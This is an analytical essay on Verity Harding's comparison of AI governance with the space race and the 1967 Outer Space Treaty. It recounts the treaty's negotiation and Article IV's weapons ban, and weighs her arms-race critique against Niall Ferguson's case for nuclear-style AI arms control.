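# Verity Harding's comparison of AI governance with the space race and the Outer Space Treaty

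## Harding's argument and the history she tells

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets the basic rules for what states may do in space. Its rules include a ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and a ban on claiming the Moon or any other part of space as territory. Governments negotiated the treaty at the United Nations during the space race, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for firsts in spaceflight from the late 1950s to the Moon landing of 1969. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, has argued since 2020 that this episode holds a lesson for artificial intelligence because it shows that rivals can agree on peaceful rules for a technology while still competing over it.

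Harding started out as an adviser to Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister. She later spent more than a decade at Alphabet, Google's parent company, first as Google's head of security policy and then as DeepMind's first global head of policy, according to the BCG Henderson Institute's podcast interview page, *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*. She now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University.

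### From a workshop to an anthology

Harding first presented the Outer Space Treaty as one of several historical examples. In 2019, while still at DeepMind, she ran a workshop with the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle to test whether people in AI could learn from how governments had handled earlier inventions. In *Lessons from history*, an August 2020 post for Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, Harding (2020) announced a year of research on four examples: the treaty, the British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that worked out rules for embryo research, the body that coordinates internet domain names (ICANN), and Europe's ban on genetically modified crops. The treaty opened the post and got most of the attention.

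Many people in AI at the time doubted, Harding wrote, that governments could reach any global agreement, even on general principles. She answered that the Outer Space Treaty's signatories had done so in 1967, in a world "at least as unsafe and complicated" as that of 2020. She thought the treaty had flaws. Its drafters had not foreseen cheap launches or private companies such as SpaceX, and she expected it to fall short as a framework for the future. But she admired their willingness to settle for a short, limited text, which meant that some rules were in place before anyone walked on the Moon. She added that nobody can simply apply the lessons of the past to the present. A reporter for the news site Quartz took up the idea and found the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, vague compared with the treaty's flat prohibitions.

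Harding's book, *AI Needs You* (2024), followed four years later. It has one chapter on space, one on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and two on the internet, before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It dropped genetically modified crops. Each history supports one demand on AI. According to the publisher's description, AI should be peaceful in intent, be subject to limits, serve a purpose other than profit, and rest on public trust. The limit in the IVF chapter is Warnock's fourteen-day rule, which allowed licensed research on human embryos up to two weeks after fertilisation and forbade experiments after that. The internet chapters move from the patient committee work behind ICANN to surveillance and the collapse of trust.

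Harding uses the space chapter, "Peace and War", to support her demand for peaceful intent. It is meant to show that political leaders can turn a technology with obvious military uses towards a shared and peaceful purpose. Space is also the only one of her cases in which the main parties were armed rivals, so discussions of the United States and China have relied on it most. She does not claim that space is the closest match overall. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay that quotes the book at length, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) reports that Harding sees the greatest similarity to today's worries about AI in the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s. She rejects outright the most common comparison, which is with the atomic bomb.

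A reviewer for the British newspaper Morning Star took the chapter's present-day parallel to be lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. On that reading, Harding claims that if governments could keep nuclear weapons out of orbit at the height of the Cold War, they can ban these weapons too.

The latest version dates from 2026. On 13 January, Harding's project held a meeting at Jesus College, Cambridge, where it circulated a short working edition of a set of essays. It published the full collection, Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), on 29 June. Joel Khalili (2026) calls the book "Reframing" in his WIRED interview with Harding, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*. The contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro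 Kono. They all criticize the description of AI as an arms race, a zero-sum contest between the United States and China that one side must win and the other lose.

Harding had complained about talk of an AI arms race in 2020 as well, but by 2026 the complaint had become central to her argument. According to the summary of her own essay in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), she accepts that nations will compete over AI but objects to the arms race framing because it feeds nationalism and sidelines the middle powers, states such as the UK, France and Japan that have influence in AI without being superpowers. She offers the space race as an analogy instead. As Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* paraphrases her, she thinks it shows how pragmatism and diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a framework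 of rules.

### From Sputnik to the signing

The main actors in Harding's history are the American presidents Dwight Eisenhower, John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. She credits them with being willing to weigh national defence against what she calls the "greater ideals" of international cooperation, and she treats the Outer Space Treaty as the high point of that effort.

The story starts on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that carried it worried Washington as much as the satellite did. It was an R-7, the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile, and The New Republic's *The Tragedy of the New Space Race* explains that a rocket that could lift a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to Chicago. Edward Teller, who had helped build the American hydrogen bomb, called the news "a technological Pearl Harbor".

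Harding thinks much of the alarm was misplaced. In a 2023 interview, Cambridge University's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?*, she traced the space race to a "misleading Cold War narrative" about the two sides' missiles. She presumably has in mind the "missile gap", the belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in long-range missiles. American spy satellites had disproved it by 1961. She sees the same thing happening with AI, where an exaggerated story about a rival pushes governments into a race. The missile gap also slightly complicates Kennedy's role in her account, since he had campaigned on it in 1960.

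Eisenhower had military options, including Project Horizon, an Army plan for an outpost on the Moon, but he chose to pursue the peaceful use of space. In January 1958 he wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes. That summer he signed the law that created NASA as a civilian agency. His government also supported a new UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), whose legal subcommittee later negotiated the Outer Space Treaty. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of the period from Cornell University Press, treats his contacts with Soviet leaders and the founding of COPUOS as signs that American policy had already turned away from the Pentagon's more colourful plans by the end of the 1950s.

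This restraint applied to weapons, but the military remained active in space. Eisenhower's government ran the Corona spy satellite programme alongside its scientific launches, and the Defense Department kept control of projects related to national security.

In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon "before this decade is out". Harding's 2020 post credits him with setting a goal that spurred governments to make policy for a technology still in its infancy. Perhaps it did, but the goal was competitive. In a recorded White House meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the point of the spending was to reach the Moon before the Russians.

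The events of the following year support Harding's argument better. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. On 20 September Kennedy asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition, and proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union. In October the Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and both superpowers supported the resolution. The joint expedition, the most generous proposal in this history, never happened. Moscow gave no clear answer, Kennedy died within ten weeks of the speech, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a shared Moon landing without congressional consent. The steps that succeeded that year were narrower and dealt with particular weapons.

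Johnson kept to those narrower steps. During the Kennedy and Johnson years, the United States dropped a satellite interceptor called SAINT and a military space plane called Dyna-Soar. In May 1966, Johnson publicly called for a treaty on the exploration of the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft the next month, the COPUOS legal subcommittee worked through them over the summer, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in December. Governments signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and it came into force on 10 October. The space race continued throughout. On the evening of the signing, a fire on the launch pad killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, who were training for the first crewed flight of the Moon programme.

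Historians of space policy give this outline fair support, at least on the American side. An article from the American Historical Association says that plans for space weapons made little progress under all three presidents, and recommends that generation of policymakers as a model for people who want to limit weapons in space today. The evidence is thinner on the Soviet side. As Chesterman points out, Harding writes mostly about the United States and Britain, and the good judgement of three presidents cannot by itself explain why the Soviet Union signed. The Cornell University Press history, in its conclusion, dates the decline of hope for a peaceful space from the Moon landing, two and a half years after the signing.

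### The argument and its two conclusions

Harding's reasoning from this history to AI has four steps.

1. The rivalry over space was intense. The two superpowers were racing with rockets that doubled as nuclear missiles, in a world at least as dangerous as the present one.
2. Leaders chose restraint anyway. They passed up weapons they might have built and kept talking to the other side.
3. An agreement followed. The rivals signed it in 1967, when neither had landed a person on the Moon and both still wanted to be the first to do so.
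4. Rivalry between great powers therefore does not rule out agreement on AI.

The fourth step, read literally, concludes only that agreement is possible. The treaty is enough to establish this, because it is a counterexample to the general claim that great powers cannot settle rules for a technology while they are racing to master it. The conclusion holds even if the second step is wrong about motives. Washington and Moscow may have signed out of pure self-interest, or because they gave up little by agreeing, but they still signed as rivals. A conclusion this modest is secure, but it provides little information about AI in particular. Something other than rivalry could still block an agreement, for instance if the parties could not verify that the others were keeping their word.

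Harding often seems to want a stronger conclusion, that AI can follow a similar path, in which leaders decide for restraint, agree early on a few principles and build on them later. In the book she calls AI, like space in the middle of the last century, "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. One of the first lessons she draws is that powerful political leadership can change the direction of a technology. This argument from analogy works only if whatever produced the 1967 agreement is also present for AI, or at least within reach. The second step therefore matters a great deal. If presidential leadership produced the agreement, better leadership might do the same for AI, but good leaders may not be enough if the cause was something peculiar to space or to the 1960s.

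Harding complains in the book that the United States has the technological power to lead today but neither the will nor the capacity to do so for the world's benefit. In the 2023 interview, she rated the chance of a UN treaty on AI as low and proposed smaller steps, including joint work on uses such as climate science and a shared refusal of the worst abuses, such as lethal autonomous weapons. Her approach to AI thus resembles the path to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty mainly in its method, with rivals agreeing on a few limits while they compete. By her standards, it could succeed without producing a similar treaty.

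## What the treaty required and why the rivals signed it

The Outer Space Treaty has seventeen articles, and only one deals with weapons. The others cover who may use space, who is responsible for what happens there, and how states should treat each other's astronauts and equipment.

Article I allows any state to explore and use space, but requires it to do so for the benefit of all countries, rich or poor. It calls this activity "the province of all mankind", a phrase the drafters never defined. In the text reproduced in the American Branch of the International Law Association's *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967), Article II's non-appropriation rule covers claims made "by means of use or occupation" as well as formal declarations, so a state cannot acquire part of the Moon by building on it. Stephen Buono (2025), in *Stairway to Heaven?*, a chapter of his Cornell University Press history,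 recounts that when the Apollo 11 crew planted an American flag in 1969, NASA declared that this was not a claim of national appropriation.

Article IV, which covers weapons, is much stricter about the Moon than about orbit. It allows only peaceful activity on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there. In orbit, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear missile may therefore pass through space on its way to a target, a satellite may spy on any country it flies over, and a state may put conventional weapons in orbit. Some analysts, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, think the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes could rule out every kind of weapon in space, but the United States and the Soviet Union never read it that way.

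Three articles deal with everyday conduct. Article V calls astronauts "envoys of mankind" and obliges states to help them in an emergency and send them home. Article VI makes each state responsible for its private operators as well as its own agencies, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise the private operators. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only governments in space, and the United States, which wanted room for companies. Under Article IX, a state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with other countries' activities must consult those countries first, but does not need their consent.

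The treaty's main verification provision, Article XII, opens stations and vehicles on the Moon to visits by other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. The treaty gives no such right for satellites, so its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit came without inspections. Article XVI lets any party leave on one year's notice.

### The fractional orbital bomb

The Soviet Union tested the limits of Article IV almost at once with its fractional orbital bombardment system, a rocket that could put a nuclear warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. *A Celestial Magna Carta* (Buono, 2025) dates the first fully successful test to two days before the signing ceremony. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the programme public on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty came into force (*News Conference of Secretary of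 Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967).

McNamara explained that an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls in an arc. The Soviet vehicle flew at about 100 miles, low enough to pass under some of the American warning radars. Nobody could tell where it would land until its braking rocket fired, roughly three minutes and 500 miles from the target. The Soviets accepted a smaller warhead and much worse accuracy in exchange for this surprise. McNamara guessed that they wanted to hit American bombers before the crews could take off.

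When reporters asked whether the weapon broke the treaty, McNamara said it did not, because it flew "a fractional orbit, not a full orbit". Memos filed with the McNamara transcript show that his colleagues were unhappy with this answer. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House space council, pointed out the next day that Article IV does not mention a full orbit. He wrote that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down early. On his reading, the weapon would break the treaty if, and only if, it carried a nuclear warhead.

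Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff agreed that the warhead was the deciding factor. Article IV forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not forbid building or testing a rocket that could do so, and nobody had evidence that the Soviet test vehicles were armed. But Keeny rejected Welsh's point about orbits. He argued that the drafters had wanted to stop states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime for blackmail, and that a weapon that would fly armed only in wartime belonged with ordinary missiles.

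The State Department used both arguments in a cable to its embassies on 10 November. The cable appears in the LBJ Library's *Further Thoughts on FOBS* (2025). The department told diplomats that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, since the warhead would not complete an orbit. It also said that the treaty would not stop the United States from building such a system if it ever wanted one.

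Keeny's argument about the missing warhead is the strongest of these because it holds on any reading of Article IV, but Washington could not check whether a Soviet vehicle was carrying a warhead. Keeny admitted that officials had not thought through what they would do if a vehicle orbited several times with unknown contents. They guessed correctly that the tests carried no warheads. Buono reports that the Soviet military kept the warheads in separate storage until 1972, after testing had stopped.

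### How the text came together

Much of the treaty predated the 1966 negotiations. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, by the NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons (1967), traces its main ideas to a speech Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in September 1960. He proposed that no state claim a celestial body, engage in warlike activities there, or put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The ban on orbital weapons was conditional on the UN verifying every launch. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had prohibited military bases and new territorial claims in Antarctica, offered an obvious model. In December 1961 the General Assembly adopted a resolution recommending free exploration and non-appropriation.

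Progress on weapons came after a frightening nuclear test. In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. The explosion turned the night sky green, pink and then red. *The Cosmic Bomb* (Buono, 2025) describes how it also filled the space around the Earth with radiation that endangered satellites and future astronauts. The test ban of August 1963 ended such explosions.

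That October, the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomed statements by both superpowers that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space. Article IV of the treaty later repeated the resolution's wording almost unchanged. Eisenhower's condition had disappeared by then. American officials settled for a public statement that would let them reopen the question of verification later or withdraw, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*. The State Department explained in its history of the treaty, reprinted by Defense Daily, that it thought American tracking systems were good enough to do without inspections.

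A second resolution, in December 1963, set out general principles on liability, astronauts and the peaceful use of space. The resolutions still had to be turned into binding law, and the approach of the Moon landings made that urgent. The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon in early 1966. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that when the two governments began negotiating over their drafts that July, they already agreed on about 80 per cent of the text.

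The American draft that Goldberg submitted, *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet draft covered all of space, and the Americans soon accepted the wider scope. That scope matters for Harding's argument because a treaty about celestial bodies alone could not have kept bombs out of Earth orbit. An article from the time, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), lists the orbital ban among the provisions that went beyond the State Department's initial plans. The Soviet side therefore contributed a good deal to this ban, the treaty's best-known rule.

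Two disputes held up the talks in the COPUOS legal subcommittee that summer. One was about inspections on the Moon. The Americans wanted full access to foreign stations at all times, while the Soviets would accept visits only on a reciprocal basis. The other was about satellite tracking stations on Earth. Moscow insisted that any country hosting one for the United States must offer the Soviet Union the same access. Countries that had already made arrangements with Washington, including Brazil, Japan and Australia, objected strongly. In September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, warned the Soviets that if they held out, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign.

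The Soviets then dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in return the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice. COPUOS announced agreement on 8 December 1966, and the General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously later that month.

### Why the rivals signed

Harding credits the treaty to the leadership of three American presidents. Chesterman finds a strong thread of the "great man of history" in this account. He writes that Warnock and Margaret Thatcher play a similar part in her chapter on IVF, as does the young senator Al Gore in her story of the internet. Chesterman notes that this focus on leaders is in tension with the book's title and closing words, which call on ordinary citizens to act.

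His objection is partly about emphasis, and Harding could answer that presidents did make these decisions. Historians have several other explanations, which are a harder problem for her because each accounts for something that leadership does not.

The most popular explanation is that the rivals gave up a weapon they did not want. A bomb stationed in orbit was expensive, inaccurate and vulnerable to attack, and a missile on the ground could do the same job better. Buono quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Buono adds that many scholars think the superpowers would never have signed if they had been able to weaponise space.

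The 1967 Senate hearings on the treaty fit this explanation well. The deputy defence secretary, Cyrus Vance, conceded that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States detecting them, but said that so few would pose no significant threat. The two sides could manage without inspections because cheating would have gained them very little.

The Soviet bombardment system also fits this explanation, though less obviously, since Moscow did build an orbital weapon. The Soviets used a brief trip through orbit to shorten the warning time. White House staff disagreed about how useful this was. Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer, argued in one of the LBJ Library memos that such weapons might help to pin American missiles in their silos at the start of a war, and that building them was "not militarily irrational". Keeny thought the plan hopeless. Either way,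 the Soviets kept the part of the idea that might have worked and gave up keeping bombs permanently in orbit, which had much less military value.

Low military value does not fully explain why the rivals signed the treaty. Air Force leaders spent much of the 1960s arguing for weapons in space, so others in government had to reject their case. Officials at the time also cited the rivalry itself. In September 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no plans to orbit such weapons. He could think of "no greater stimulus" to a Soviet programme than an American one, according to a document released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency. A 1963 planning paper published by the Office of the Historian recommended keeping these weapons out of space "so long as the USSR refrains". That condition suggests that the United States still had some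 interest in them. Both sides were better off without orbital bombs, but each wanted some assurance that the other would hold back, and the treaty helped to provide it.

Fear of territorial claims explains the timing better. In 1966 neither side could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so a ban on claiming territory there protected whichever side lost the race. A State Department paper warned that such claims would carry existing conflicts beyond the Earth and restrict other countries' access. But most of the evidence for this fear is American. Dembling and Arons note that Moscow made no claim when a Soviet probe carrying the national flag hit the Moon in 1959.

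Both countries also wanted their satellites left alone. This partly explains the 1963 test ban, since nuclear explosions in space threatened everyone's satellites. It also helps explain why the Outer Space Treaty does not mention spying from orbit, though the two governments had argued for years about whether it was legitimate. American officials assured the Senate that observation from space could continue. A ban on spy satellites would have deprived both sides of something they valued and removed their main way of checking on each other.

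Smaller states and lawyers had been pressing for rules since the 1950s. The American Bar Association came out against claims on celestial bodies in 1959, and two years later a group of lawyers from across the Americas drafted a "Magna Carta of Space" that banned war there forever. In *Two nations, a horrible accident, and the urgent need to understand*, the journalist Khari Johnson gives much of the credit for the treaty to diplomats from countries that feared being caught between the superpowers.

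These states influenced the treaty's principles and wording, but they had little success in getting the superpowers to give up anything valuable. Brazil succeeded in moving the promise that space would benefit all countries from the preamble into Article I, where it would have legal force. India thought it "disastrous" that the weapons ban left out conventional arms, but the ban was not extended to them. Egypt wanted space powers to provide facilities for countries without space programmes, and did not get that either.

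Leadership, the remaining explanation, cannot explain why the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit succeeded and the joint Moon expedition did not, because Kennedy supported both. The difference in what they required is a much better explanation. The expedition would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to share rockets and secrets, while the ban only required them to go without a weapon that neither had much use for.

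Leadership can still explain why governments accepted an agreement that required little of them when they could have declined it. The 1963 resolutions were not binding, and Washington could have left them that way. Johnson chose to seek a treaty in the middle of the Vietnam War, partly because his government wanted to show that the superpowers could still cooperate. His administration then had to persuade senators who doubted that the Soviets would keep their word. Rusk brought in General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assured them that American military work in space would probably grow under the treaty because the United States would have to monitor the Soviets. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

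## What Harding concludes for AI

Harding's advice on AI starts from choices like Johnson's decision to seek a treaty in 1966, when he did not have to. She argues that political leaders can steer a technology and that a short early agreement is better than waiting a long time for a complete one. She also wants AI to have a peaceful purpose and thinks rivals can cooperate while they compete.

### Four lessons from the treaty

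In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding bases her faith in leadership on the view that all technology is political. Politics and culture determine whose research gets funded and which rules apply to the results.

Chesterman's "great man" objection fits the way the book tells this story, but Harding made the argument more carefully in her 2020 post. She wrote that geopolitics lies behind every government's technology strategy, and that people who want cooperation should find out what motivates governments and use it. This version fits the evidence about 1967 rather well, since Johnson's government helped turn interests that both superpowers already had into a treaty. A leader who wanted the same for AI would have to look for something that the United States and China would both be better off without.

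In the 2020 post, Harding also argues for short agreements. She wrote that the treaty's limited nature "was a feature and not a flaw", because nobody could predict how spaceflight would develop and a few early principles gave governments something to build on.

In GZERO Media's *The future of space*, the space lawyer Tanja Masson-Zwaan points out that four more treaties built on the Outer Space Treaty, all in the 1960s and 1970s. The UN has produced no space treaty since then, and the Belfer Center's *New Space Race* describes the existing rules as written for an era that no longer exists.

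Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised this problem in Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*. He expected any first set of rules to contain mistakes or go out of date, so he wanted governments to create a body that could adjust them. His point seems right, and it matters more for AI than for space, because a rule about the most capable models can be out of date within months. Khan also noted that algorithms were already everywhere in 2020, whereas the treaty came before anyone had reached the Moon. An agreement on AI can now come early only for systems that do not exist yet.

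What Harding means by a peaceful purpose is less clear. The treaty left armed forces free to use orbit, so it is a precedent for declaring a peaceful purpose while military use continues. Even that aspiration has gradually eroded as states increasingly use space for surveillance and reconnaissance, according to the University of St Andrews' *Discussing the Importance of Peace in Space*. The most definite limit Harding has proposed for AI is refusing lethal autonomous weapons, which would resemble the treaty's narrow ban on weapons in orbit.

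Harding's 2026 work relies most on the idea that competition and cooperation can coexist. In the July 2026 WIRED interview, she told Khalili that competition is "normal and healthy" and named security, food security and disease as problems countries could work on together. She compares cooperation to a muscle that withers without exercise, so small joint projects have value even when the large questions can't be resolved.

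Her colleague Aleksei Turobov thinks some of this is already happening. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes international forums that agree on applying AI to shared problems without requiring the same regulations everywhere. But the history of the 1960s supports joint restraint more than joint projects, since the plan for a shared Moon expedition was abandoned.

### Why space and not the bomb

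Harding told the BCG Henderson Institute that nuclear arms control is a counterproductive analogy for AI. She told Khalili that people used the Cold War as a comparison because it was the last arms race in living memory. She worries that governments that think of AI as a lethal weapon will rule out the cooperation they need to make it safe and spread its benefits.

Others object to the nuclear comparison on technical grounds. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed" because it overemphasizes weapons and raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. Chesterman adds that nuclear energy depends on specific materials, while AI is hard to define and contain.

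These differences also weaken the comparison with space, because rockets too are specialised, expensive and difficult to hide. If AI is too broad for lessons from the bomb to apply, it is not obvious why lessons from space should apply.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons on AI and found that much of their value did not depend on a close match between the two. Researchers used the history to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn from failed policies, and to get ambitious proposals considered. Harding could defend her use of space in the same way, since her modest conclusion needs only one case of rivals agreeing, but then she could not dismiss the comparison with nuclear weapons merely because it is a poor match.

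The two comparisons also overlap, because Article IV is itself a nuclear arms control rule. *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the origins of space governance to the "crucible of the nuclear age". So the best-known success in Harding's history is a success of nuclear arms control. Chesterman even thinks the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have served her book better than the space race did.

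Harding's preference for the Outer Space Treaty makes most sense as a choice of emphasis. The treaty covers exploration, rescue and private operators as well as weapons, and that breadth suits AI, which has so many civilian uses.

### The case against the arms race framing

Harding's main complaint about the arms race framing is that it is self-fulfilling. "By believing it to be true, you make it true," she told Khalili. In her 2026 essay, as quoted by Computer Weekly, she argues that leaders who think they are racing towards a finish line nobody can locate will follow a single rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Their rivals see this and do the same, which gives both sides more evidence that they are in a race.

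Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution who disagrees with Harding about much else, gives one example. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he recounts that in May 2026 President Trump postponed an order to set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Trump signed a weaker version in June.

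Harding thinks two groups made the framing popular: people who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous in the wrong hands and wanted democracies to control it, and opponents of regulation who found fear of China useful. She also blames the AI companies, which gain power by presenting the technology as so new that only they can manage it.

But the rivalry began with more than rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Harding has never entirely denied that the rivalry is real. Around the time her book came out, she granted in The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* that there was "some truth" in the arms race narrative, and in 2026 she calls competition inevitable. Her defensible claim is that the arms race framing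 makes an existing rivalry worse.

Her point about the finish line is a good argument against talk of winning. The US government called its July 2025 strategy "Winning the AI Race", and the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises it for treating innovation as a zero-sum game. But the nuclear arms race had no finish line either, and it still mattered who was ahead and by how much. Ferguson quotes the AI company Anthropic's argument that an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". Harding answers that nationalism would not make AI safer or any country stronger, even if there were a point at which one country became dominant.

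The space race is an odd comparison to offer in place of the arms race, because it did have a finish line and the United States crossed it first. Harding has the treaty in mind, but many people will think of the Moon landing. *Against the new space race* argues that space race rhetoric about AI encourages zero-sum thinking and puts pressure on governments to regulate less, which is much the same complaint that Harding makes about the arms race framing. Some of the people who first promoted the AI race also compared it to the space race. Transformer cites a sponsored article by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS that called the AI contest at least as consequential.

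### From American leadership to the middle powers

In a section near the end of the book, "The Red, White, and Blue Elephant in the Room", Harding argued that the United States had another chance to lead, half a century after the treaty. Chesterman noted that she borrowed some advice from the investor Warren Buffett, who told the singer Bono to appeal to America's greatness rather than its conscience when asking for help against AIDS in Africa. Harding wanted the United States to start the process because it led the field. The Kirkus reviewer who reported this thought she was probably right, but found it hard to see how global talks could take place.

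By July 2026 Harding was calling for a coalition of middle powers, and she suggested to Khalili that it include Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. India would bring scale, the UK talent and start-ups, and Canada critical minerals. Together they would have more leverage than any of them has alone. Without such a coalition, she expects "vassal states" that have to pick one superpower or the other.

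Harding was already interested in these countries in her 2020 post, where she complained that discussions of AI undervalued Japan and the ties between the UK, Canada and France. Her view of the United States changed, however. In 2024 she hoped that it would lead, but by 2026 she blamed its isolationism for much of the tension.

Harding does not want each country to build everything for itself. Her project at the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. In the school's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Diane Coyle advises countries to secure their place in global production networks instead.

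The 1967 treaty gives this plan little support, because the superpowers settled most of the hard questions between themselves. The argument over tracking stations is a partial exception. Brazil, Japan and Australia had arrangements that the United States valued, and their objections probably helped defeat the Soviet demand for equal access. That is close to what Harding means by leverage, but these countries were protecting their own arrangements, and the United States was on their side.

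A better precedent would be the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Canada and other medium-sized states pushed through without the United States, Russia or China. None of the three has joined it, which shows the weakness of this approach.

Recent events are not encouraging for a coalition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the European Union followed in late June 2026 after France had initially opposed it. The UK and India have also signed. At least five of Harding's six countries therefore already belong to an American-led initiative, counting France through the EU.

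In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the policy writer expects the UK, South Korea and Japan to prefer their own deals with the United States. He estimates that an allied frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, still regards a reluctant coalition of such countries as the next best hope, although most of them rely on American technology. A coalition could bargain over access and propose rules, but it could not by itself bind the United States and China the way the 1967 treaty bound the two states that had the rockets.

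### Ferguson's case for nuclear arms control

Ferguson thinks the race is real and that nuclear arms control is the history to learn from. He sees two races, one between the United States and China and another among a handful of American companies, which he compares to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*.

Ferguson's argument depends on fear. In 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Ferguson thinks such models favour attack in the short run, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find and patch them all. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Ferguson wrote in June that until then the United States had a weapon China lacked, much as it alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, though he calls this analogy "admittedly imperfect".

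China might therefore decide to act before the United States does. Its obvious target would be Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson thinks China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist.

To prevent this, Ferguson wants the two governments to negotiate an arms control agreement that covers AI. They would use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tried to do with nuclear weapons. AI companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Ferguson thinks the United States needs a deal too, because the war with Iran has depleted its munitions and it spends more on debt interest than on defence.

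The timing is the weakest part of this plan. By Ferguson's own account, the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up. He expects China to negotiate sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hatz cites research that attributes the rejection to a Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. On that account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

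Ferguson answers that Beijing has more to fear because today's US government lacks the restraint that Truman's showed. That may be true, but frightened governments do not always negotiate, and his own Taiwan scenario depends on that.

Others share his broader belief that nuclear history offers lessons for AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that past arms races are a warning about how competition spreads unsafe technology. It also treats the stigma attached to nuclear weapons as a model for norms against dangerous AI.

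Harding and Ferguson draw on different history, but both want Washington and Beijing to hold back. Ferguson also provides evidence for Harding's worry about language. He thinks news reports "almost certainly exaggerate" the importance of AI in the American campaign against Iran but still frighten America's adversaries.

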